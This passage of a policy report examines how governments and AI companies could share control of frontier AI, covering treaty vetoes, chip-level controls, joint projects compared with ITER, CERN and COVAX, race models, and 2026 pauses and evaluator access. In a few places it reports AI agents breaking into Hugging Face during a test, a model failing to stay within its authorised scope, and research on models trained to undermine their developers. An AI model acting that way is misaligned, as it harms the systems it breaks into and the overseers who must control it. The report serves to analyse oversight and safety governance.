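The first rule is cautious, because each government can veto a medium-sized run before it starts. The technical body can pause a run without asking anyone first, but each council member may use the same veto against its decisions, and the text makes no exception for pauses. A government could therefore keep its own company's run going after the technical body had found it dangerous.

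The emergency rule has a similar weakness. The director-general can tighten the limit at once, but the looser limit returns if the council is deadlocked after 30 days. A stricter treaty would keep the new limit until both governments agreed to lift it, which would give the director-general much more power. The draft's requirement for unanimous amendments prevents either government from weakening the treaty alone, but also from strengthening it alone when a new danger appears.

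The rule on inspections would let the United States or China protect itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) identifies this problem in nuclear arms control, where states with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from penalties, and recommends that AI agreements include safeguards against it. A common solution is to exclude the accused member from the vote, but in a council of two the accuser would then decide alone. Adding a third member would make this exclusion more workable.

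The treaty partly compensates for this by relying on other sources of information. Each government would use its own satellites and intelligence services, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers, so they could learn of a violation even if the council could not agree to send inspectors.

If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may, as a last resort, sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member should try sanctions and diplomacy first if there is time, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if condemning it required a unanimous vote, the United States or China could block a verdict against itself.

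The draft therefore requires more consent to inspect a data centre than to bomb it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* justifies the clause on force by pointing out that states can already defend themselves and that clear rules may deter violations and limit abuse. It also sets short deadlines for resolving disputes, such as five days to explain suspicious activity, in the hope that members will wait for a ruling. But if the accused government can block every peaceful step, the others have less reason to wait.

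### Chips that obey several governments

Governments could also build consent rules into AI chips. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would add a security processor to a chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how states could control such rules together. In its basic design, a chip accepts new rules only if every state in a small group has signed them digitally, so no government can use the system to cripple a rival's chips. But every new restriction then needs the consent of the state that worries least about the risk. If nine states each had a 0.9 probability of signing a restriction, it would again pass only 39 percent of the time.

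Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without valid rules would shut down. A deadlock would therefore stop the chips, because they need enough governments to let them continue, whereas a system with a kill switch runs until someone stops it.

If every government had to sign, one could threaten to shut down everybody's chips by refusing. This would be especially dangerous if that government had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If the system required two signatures out of three, two states could join forces against the third.

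The states could instead adopt new rules by a vote, such as six of nine. A major power would probably insist on enough votes to block a decision, so it would still have a veto. Different decisions could also require different approvals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which different kinds of updates can need approval from different parties. A coalition could use this to require few signatures to impose a temporary restriction and many to remove it.

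A power to shut down all chips might be acceptable if it covered only chips used to develop new AI. Chips that run existing services could fall back on a permanent basic set of rules, so a hospital would not lose its systems because governments were arguing about a training run. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

Much of the rest is also untested, because the reports describe a proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that building it would involve significant technical challenges. Nobody has shown that a chip could reliably distinguish a dangerous computation from a harmless one, since the danger often depends on what people do with the result. The security processor might also contain a hidden flaw that one government could exploit, or an owner with plenty of time might succeed in tampering with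 it. Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still have to check some chips.

They think an agreement that only verified what chips were doing would probably be more stable than one that also enforced limits on them. If one side caught the other cheating, it could abandon the limits immediately. Under enforcement, the side that had complied might be unable to free its own chips while the cheater moved ahead.

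### If the host state seizes the data centre

Any of these arrangements could fail if soldiers from the host country entered the data centre. The host would gain the chips and perhaps the staff. If the model was running, the host might also get a readable copy of the weights, and the pieces held by other governments would no longer protect them.

A kill switch that depends on a signal from abroad is useless if the host cuts the connection first. Chips that need regular permission to keep running would eventually stop, but if each permission lasted three months, the host might have most of that time to use the model or defeat the controls. Daily permission would leave much less time, but a broken cable or a missed signature could then stop every service that used the chips.

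A coalition can make it harder for one member to seize its computing power by spreading its data centres across several countries. Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing power would be in the United States, which could seize that half but would have to attack or coerce allies to get the rest. With half of the chips, a training run would take about twice as long. The other founders could withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States. They could also continue the project with their own half of the chips if they had kept a usable copy of the model.

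Spreading sites across host countries protects computing power better than it protects a finished model. Running a model can take far fewer chips than training it, so one seized site might be enough to run it. Adding hosts also adds governments that might seize a site. If each of nine hosts had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one seizure would be almost 9 percent. Forethought acknowledges that adding participants could make the project's secrets harder to keep. The coalition could limit this risk by keeping readable weights at only a few sites, but those sites would then be more valuable to their hosts.

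Forethought places half of the project's computing power in the United States because the project would otherwise be less attractive to Washington, and because electricity is generally cheaper there than in other likely founding countries. Spreading the chips more evenly would do more to deter an American seizure. With equal shares among the nine founders, the United States would control only 11 percent.

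## One joint project or separate national efforts

Members that want a say over frontier AI can build it together under one management, or each can run its own programme and compare results. These approaches differ in cost, how soon they produce anything, how much work members duplicate, and who is answerable when something fails.

A joint project would cost each country less than a national one. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028. Five countries would spend $103 billion in total if each built its own, but only about $4.1 billion each if they shared one. Even if joint management tripled the price, each would pay $12.4 billion, still well below the cost of building alone. The saving applies mainly to training, which costs the same however many people later use the model. Running a model costs more with every user, so pooling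 saves much less there.

Delay could easily cancel this advantage. In the same projection, the price of a leading cluster grows 1.9-fold each year. If the shared cluster opened three years late, the newest ones elsewhere would cost almost seven times as much (1.9³ ≈ 6.9), and the five countries would own a machine far behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues advise caution about these figures, and the growth may slow.

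### A reactor made of everyone's parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the best-known warning about joint projects. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), Europe pays almost half of the construction cost as the host, and the other six split the rest equally. Each share is about 9.1 percent, so India owes as much as the United States despite having a far smaller economy.

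ITER's members contribute mostly parts instead of money. Each has set up a "domestic agency", which hires companies to make that member's parts and ship them to France. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) explains that the project states its costs in a virtual currency, the ITER unit of account, while each member calculates the real cost of its parts in its own currency.

The journal Science (2014) reports that the members divided the work this way because they all wanted experience for a future fusion industry. Six countries make superconducting cable for the magnets, and the 5,000-tonne vacuum vessel comes partly from South Korea and partly from Europe. In terms of joint-product theory, each contribution gives a member both a share in the reactor and an industrial skill it keeps. The skill probably made governments more willing to contribute, but spreading it raised the total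 cost because several countries had to learn the same difficult work.

### What the 2013 assessment found

ITER's founding agreement requires a management assessment every two years. Bill Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment. The ITER Council, which represents all the members, restricted the report to a small group of readers, but the New Yorker published a leaked summary. It warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

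The central organisation in France oversaw the design, enforced technical standards and would assemble the reactor, but it had little authority over the seven agencies that supplied the parts. An agency that disagreed with the central organisation could bypass it and apply pressure through its own government's delegates to the council. The council acted only by unanimous decision, so one member could keep a dispute open. According to Science, the assessment found that this had a devastating effect on cost and schedule.

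The nationalities of managers and staff at the centre also had to reflect the division of funding. Japan received the right to name the first director-general after it lost the contest to host the reactor, and the members let it name the second, Osamu Motojima, as well. Motojima said he could not always appoint the best-qualified people. Robert Iotti, the council's chair, replied that Motojima had been free to do so but had not always resisted political pressure.

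It was therefore hard to say who was responsible for the delays. The assessment called ITER's leadership weak, but Iotti acknowledged that some of the obstacles were outside Motojima's control. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. By the spring of 2014, US Senator Dianne Feinstein had also threatened to remove the $150 million requested for ITER from the next year's budget. Iotti said the council was carrying out all 11 of the assessment's recommendations.

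Bernard Bigot took over in March 2015, when the council also endorsed a plan responding to the assessment, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Bigot wrote in *Nuclear physics* that he had accepted the job on condition that he have full authority over the whole project. The domestic agencies kept their separate legal identities, but their managers joined the central team's managers on an executive board that met at least once a month.

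### What ITER has cost so far

When the project began in earnest in 2006, its members expected to complete the reactor in 2016. By early 2014 that date had slipped to 2020. The project drew up further schedules in 2016 and 2024:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | 2035 | 2035 | About none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
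| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

The nine-year delay in the first row overstates the setback. The 2016 plan called for a brief, low-energy test in 2025, followed by more assembly. The reactor will now start with more of its parts in place and go straight into 27 months of research. The last row is a better measure of the delay, because the reactor exists to produce energy from deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen.

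By 2014 ITER's estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. Later estimates are hard to compare. The US Congressional Research Service estimates that the cost rose from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) cites an estimate by the EU's auditors that Europe's contribution alone will cost €25.8 billion. The two estimates must cover different things, because Europe pays for about 45 percent of construction, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and 45 percent of $32.4 billion is less than $15 billion. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that ITER's present head, Pietro Barabaschi, said in 2024 that the latest delay would add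 €5 billion but gave no total, because members pay in kind.

A member can also have trouble estimating its own costs. The estimated American contribution to ITER rose from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in 2014, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*. A second office in the same government department estimated as much as $6.5 billion, mainly because it allowed more for unforeseen costs and delays. GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, found that the department could not use its estimates as a firm baseline, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule.

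The weak centre explains only part of this. The ITER Organization blames the later delays on factory closures during the pandemic, repairs to faulty components, overoptimistic planning and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before. The 2016 plan failed even though it came after Bigot's reforms. More recently, the work has gone faster than planned. In July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

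ITER has also held together since Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian firms still make parts of the magnets and exhaust system, although the war has added paperwork. Barabaschi says no member's contribution is indispensable, but replacing one could cause delays.

A separate effort may produce results sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American start-up, expects its first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) by 2027. But this is the company's own forecast, its machine is smaller, and private firms draw on decades of public research.

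### Why CERN had less trouble

CERN's members pay mainly in cash, through contributions based on national income. One management plans the work, hires the staff and places the contracts. The approved budget for CERN's Large Hadron Collider was 2.6 billion Swiss francs, but a review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million more, an overrun of 18 percent. The collider started in September 2008 instead of 2005. A fault stopped it nine days later, and repairs took more than a year. CERN's record is still much better than ITER's.

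Cash payments from members probably helped CERN, since a manager with money can change a supplier or design without asking a member to rewrite its contracts at home. But CERN also had an easier task. It had been building accelerators since the 1950s and put the Large Hadron Collider in an existing tunnel. ITER had to create an organisation and a design at the same time, for a machine nearly ten times as large as any of its kind. It also has to satisfy the French nuclear regulator, which briefly halted assembly in 2022.

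In-kind contributions can work. Research groups from many countries built much of the equipment for the Large Hadron Collider's detectors and delivered it to CERN. According to a Chatham House essay on whether CERN could be a model for AI, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories contributed to the collider over a decade.

An AI cluster should be easier to assemble than either machine, because members can buy its thousands of nearly identical chips and servers ready-made. Chatham House expects such a cluster to grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. The main temptation would be to give every member a data centre, which could slow training. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread over separate sites (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT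 for AI*).

### Buying vaccines together

COVAX had months to work with, rather than the decades that ITER and CERN had. The World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for many countries at once. Richer members could buy through it with their own money, while donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million, about 45 percent of the target.

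Governments that bought their own COVID-19 vaccines got them faster than those that relied on COVAX, the joint purchasing program. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December 2020, and COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. By the end of that year, most people in rich countries had received two doses, while fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received at least one.

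COVAX had to raise money before it could sign large contracts, and by then rich governments had reserved much of the early vaccine supply. Many of those governments had also joined COVAX, so they were competing with a pool they belonged to. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer in India, and in the spring of 2021 India held back vaccine exports to fight its own epidemic. A joint AI project would run a similar risk if most of its computing power were in one country.

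National buying was wasteful. Governments ordered from several manufacturers as insurance, because nobody knew which vaccines would work, and some ended up with far more doses than they needed, but COVAX later distributed many of the surplus doses as donations. Separate buying also made it clearer who was accountable. British voters could blame their own government for a shortage, but Ghanaians could not vote out COVAX's managers, its donors or the government of India.

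Buying vaccines alone was not a better option for most poorer countries, because they could not have outbid Europe or the United States. A pool can work when its members have money, as it did in the European Union. The EU negotiated contracts for all 27 of its countries, and small members could buy on the same terms as large ones. It started more slowly than Britain but had largely caught up by the end of 2021.

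A joint AI project would have to compete for chips much as COVAX competed for vaccines. Belfield expects companies to have ordered the leading generation of chips before governments finish negotiating, so he suggests that a joint project commit in advance to buying the next one. COVAX made a similar commitment on behalf of poorer countries, but this did not help until donors had provided the cash.

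### Ten institutes test the same models

Testing AI does not require a machine on the scale of ITER, and governments have run their own tests while comparing methods through a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's AI Security Institute became its coordinator. The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

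Its members carried out three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025:

| Date | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, invented facts, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, attempts to bypass safeguards |
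| July 2025 | Open and closed models acting as agents | English and others | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks |

Britain, Singapore and the United States led the first of the three exercises. The participants' reports on the other two name every member except the United States, the country with the most frontier models.

In the second exercise, the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the AI judge's reliability when the teams checked it against human readers. An apparent difference in safeguards between two languages could therefore come from the tested model or from the judge.

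The teams concluded that literal translation was not enough. A request for help with a local tax fraud, for example, may make no sense in a country without that tax, so the model would look safer there than it is. Human readers also needed clearer instructions. If a model refuses a request and then gives half of the dangerous answer, one reader might count that as safe and another as harmful.

Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps and use tools such as web browsers. The third exercise therefore concentrated on how to run the tests, not on which model did best. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. A laboratory's test settings can change a score a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a practice system on each independent attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a 20 percent success rate,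 while a team that allows five and counts any success will report 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Both figures are correct, but a government that saw only one of them could badly misjudge the danger.

The institutes duplicate one another's work on purpose, since a second team can find mistakes that the first missed. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they also make the teams more likely to make the same mistake. If all ten use the same tasks and the same AI judge, they provide little more evidence than one institute would. A network would do best to agree on how to report settings and scores and let its members write some of their tests separately.

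Each institute still answers to its own government, so if several test a model and all miss the same danger, no joint authority has to explain why.

### Four plans to build AI together

Several proposals go further and would have governments develop advanced AI jointly. As in Forethought's plan, governments would pool money and computing power, but these proposals divide control differently.

| Proposal | Funding | Control |
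|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30 to €35 billion over three years, from the EU, member countries and companies | A board of member countries, with two independent expert boards |
| Partnership of middle-sized powers | No total given; money, computing power, data or staff from members | For the founding members to decide |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Collective support from member states | A single institution under its member states |
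| US-led allied partnership | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars, from governments and companies | The US government, after consulting its partners |

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, sets the budget at €30 to €35 billion so that Europe could afford competitive computing power. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes how the institution would be organised. Its first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. Some researchers would work in-house, while programme directors would pay outside teams to pursue risky ideas, as the American defence research agency ARPA has done. Companies could contribute funding, but the member countries would keep ultimate control.

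The plan avoids one of ITER's mistakes by putting the researchers in one place, with computing at one to five separate sites. It would use an EU legal form called a joint undertaking, which is supposed to combine public accountability with the speed of a start-up. Europe's ITER agency is also a joint undertaking, though under a different treaty, so the legal form alone will not keep costs down.

The budget would probably be too small to compete at the frontier. Spread evenly over three years, the annual budget would be roughly 2 percent of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations replies that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with limited resources, and that research into trustworthy AI could change the field's direction. This is a better argument for a research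 laboratory than for a rival to OpenAI, because a laboratory can make useful discoveries without the largest cluster.

A CERN for AI that worked only on safety would have other difficulties. Chatham House points out that it would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information about them. Some tests might require a copy of a model, which its developer would fear losing. The institution might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see new dangers early. But Chatham House also thinks the institution might be well placed to negotiate access to advanced models, which would let researchers compare more of them than any single laboratory could. Supporters add that it could supply test methods that companies have little reason to produce.

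The second plan comes from Abecassis and colleagues, who want middle-sized powers to build a frontier model together so they don't have to depend on American or Chinese ones. They compare a joint project with buying access to foreign models, adopting free ones and backing national companies, and rate only the joint project as competitive, independent and affordable. These ratings are their own, and the project does not exist yet. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. This includes people born elsewhere who now work in America, many of whom might not want to move.

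The partnership would start with far less computing power than the United States. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, which cover only part of the world's computing power, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. Five planned European sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each would narrow the gap, but the plan assumes that American companies will keep selling those chips. The partnership would therefore still rely on the United States for its most important component, although it is meant to reduce that reliance.

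Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions and leaders who are free to run the project, but they leave the voting rules to the founders. ITER's members also agreed on what to build, and much of their trouble came from how they made decisions.

The Multinational AGI Consortium is mainly of historical interest. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed it in an October 2023 paper of the same name. Members would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere except at one highly secure institution and share the benefits among themselves. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, would remain legal elsewhere. If the ban held, it would end duplication and racing, but the paper explicitly leaves aside whether governments could agree on such a ban or enforce it. No comparable institution would exist to check the consortium's work, so a mistake its own staff missed might go unnoticed.

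Belfield's partnership would include the United States and allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. He rejects CERN and ITER as models because advanced AI has military uses, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme that gave allies technology and aircraft according to how much they contributed. He acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and overruns.

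The partners would begin with a pilot cluster and decide after each generation whether to pay for the next, which would limit their losses from a failure. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy, safety and preventing misuse, but below a national project on security and last on feasibility.

Belfield thought allied money would attract Washington because he expected a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars to stretch even the largest companies. That argument is weaker now that American companies are spending on that scale without allied money. The allies' chipmaking equipment gives them more leverage, as in Forethought's plan.

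Belfield thinks that votes or a consensus rule would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so it would probably make the final decisions itself. The allies could object or withdraw. But the clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. A partner that left in protest at an unsafe release could therefore stop funding the next cluster, but could not take back its share of the one that had trained the model.

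## AI companies as members of a safety regime

The companies that would have to slow down under a safety agreement compete for customers, so how much business each would lose by delaying depends on whether the others delay too.

Suppose one developer is 13 weeks ahead of its closest rival, both progress at the same speed, and a safety agreement calls for a six-week pause.

| Who pauses | Leader's lead afterwards |
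|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 weeks |
| Leader only | 7 weeks |
| Follower only | 19 weeks |
| Both | 13 weeks |

A leading company that pauses alone gives up almost half of its lead, and with it some of the extra sales that come from having the best model. If the follower also pauses, the leader keeps its lead and both companies lose some income. The follower has fewer sales to lose, but it may also have less money to cover its expenses during the pause.

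Under a limit on model capability, the leader reaches the limit first, and the follower can keep working until it gets there too. If the limit lasted longer than 13 weeks, the leader would lose its whole advantage. Leaders therefore have reason to prefer pauses that start on the same day for everyone, while followers may prefer limits on capability.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. In an open letter quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to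 develop the tools for a joint slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a transformative AI first. Each has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. That number is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a team that chooses 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk. Being careful slows a team down, and the team with the highest value of skill minus care finishes first. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

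Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses care s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Its expected payoff is then about s − 0.2 too, because a safe win is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − 0.2 is no more than s(1 − e), which means that s can be at most 0.2/e. In general, the leader can afford a level of care equal to its lead divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. The resulting chance of disaster is:

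| Leader's advantage in skill | e = 1 (losing is as bad as disaster) | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team with a larger lead can take more precautions without losing the race, so close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous. Adding teams can also raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so can better information about everyone's capabilities. That last finding is a problem for proposals that companies publish how advanced their models are. Evidence of how careful a rival is might instead lower the risk, since a company may be more willing to wait if it can check that its competitor is waiting.

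Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied the argument to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They expect companies to cooperate more readily if they trust one another, gain a lot from joint restraint and would all suffer badly without it. It also helps if a company loses little when it cooperates and others don't, and gains little by defecting. In the 13-week example, if the leader cooperates and the follower doesn't, the leader loses six weeks and the follower gains six.

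Their paper drops some of the earlier model's assumptions. AI development may be a continuing struggle to stay ahead, with no finish line. Being first may also bring little advantage, because a later entrant can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies also have ordinary reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. But customers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, and its failures may hurt people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

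*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) presented a later model in which the effect of regulation depended on the length of the race. If one company could soon dominate a field, companies that ignored safety tended to win at society's expense, and regulation could help. In a long race, society did better under some conditions when companies took more risks, so the same rule could do harm.

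Competition might also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He concedes that this works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the 2013 model omits this competitive pressure to improve safety.

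### How much of a lead a pause uses

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. A two-week pause would use up about an eighth of that lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. In the table, "a few months" means three, and each month is 30 days.

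| Length of pause | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 47% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| 90 days | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

These shares are only a rough guide. Published gaps are based on released models, but a company may have a much better unreleased one. A pause also seldom stops all of a company's work. When Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, its other research could continue. Followers learn from the leader's releases, so a slower leader may slow them as well. If AI is speeding up AI research, losing a week late in the year may reduce progress more than losing a week early in it.

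### What the companies held back

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model explains the rule's appeal, since a company with a lead loses less by waiting. But the rule removes the promise in close races, which are the most dangerous ones in the same model.

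OpenAI stopped work after problems had occurred. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Axios reported that this led OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, to pause the company's model training. A two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for models intended for release. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

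Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had by then proposed that companies slow down before the next accident. He suggested three steps:

- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

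Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He and Elon Musk supported slowing down, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that companies should police themselves and need neither a cartel nor anyone's permission, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meta has therefore accepted the idea of companies restraining themselves, but not of doing so jointly.

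At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and would not use any new model in research on its successors for the first 14 days after training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

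It is hard to tell how much of this was a sacrifice. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, to better protect its model weights. But the company says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more, which is some sacrifice whatever the original schedule was. An evaluator with access to the planning documents from before November could help settle the question.

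On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies observe a shared limit until they have better ways to monitor what AI systems do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that the limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Companies would agree not to go below a certain score. On a logarithmic version of the measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

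A leading company suggested this limit, although it would bind the leader first. But developers measure perplexity on different texts, and a model that reasons at length before answering can become more capable without its perplexity changing. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify which safety milestone would lift the limit or who would check it. Neither report mentions another developer agreeing.

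### Whether the evaluators have arrived

Outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic by mid-October. The company first named Accenture, a consulting firm, and then admitted six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the METR team received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. The team may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

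Most evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's approval before it publishes its findings. Evaluators in a middle tier may publish without permission but do not work inside the company as an employee would.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months and publish two reports, one of them on whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* calls the four groups good choices but says the terms fall short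 of the employee-like access that Altman promised. A temporary project with access to selected documents is a smaller commitment than Anthropic's.

Financial ties complicate the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a company should evaluate it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This tie is weaker than a contract, but it gives sceptics a reason to want more than one evaluator.

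Freedom Bunker reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80 percent of the increase came from AI doing AI research. Under the arrangement, Anthropic could not suppress this finding, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take the estimate largely on trust.

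Even full access would not let evaluators reliably predict what a model will do. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings tested.

### Who decides under the joint promises

Companies have made joint promises through three main arrangements. The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members share safety research and agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The companies govern the forum themselves, whereas the two later arrangements, the White House accord of 29 September and the Paris declaration of November, involve governments.

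| Instrument | Main promises by companies | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing research and warnings | The members |
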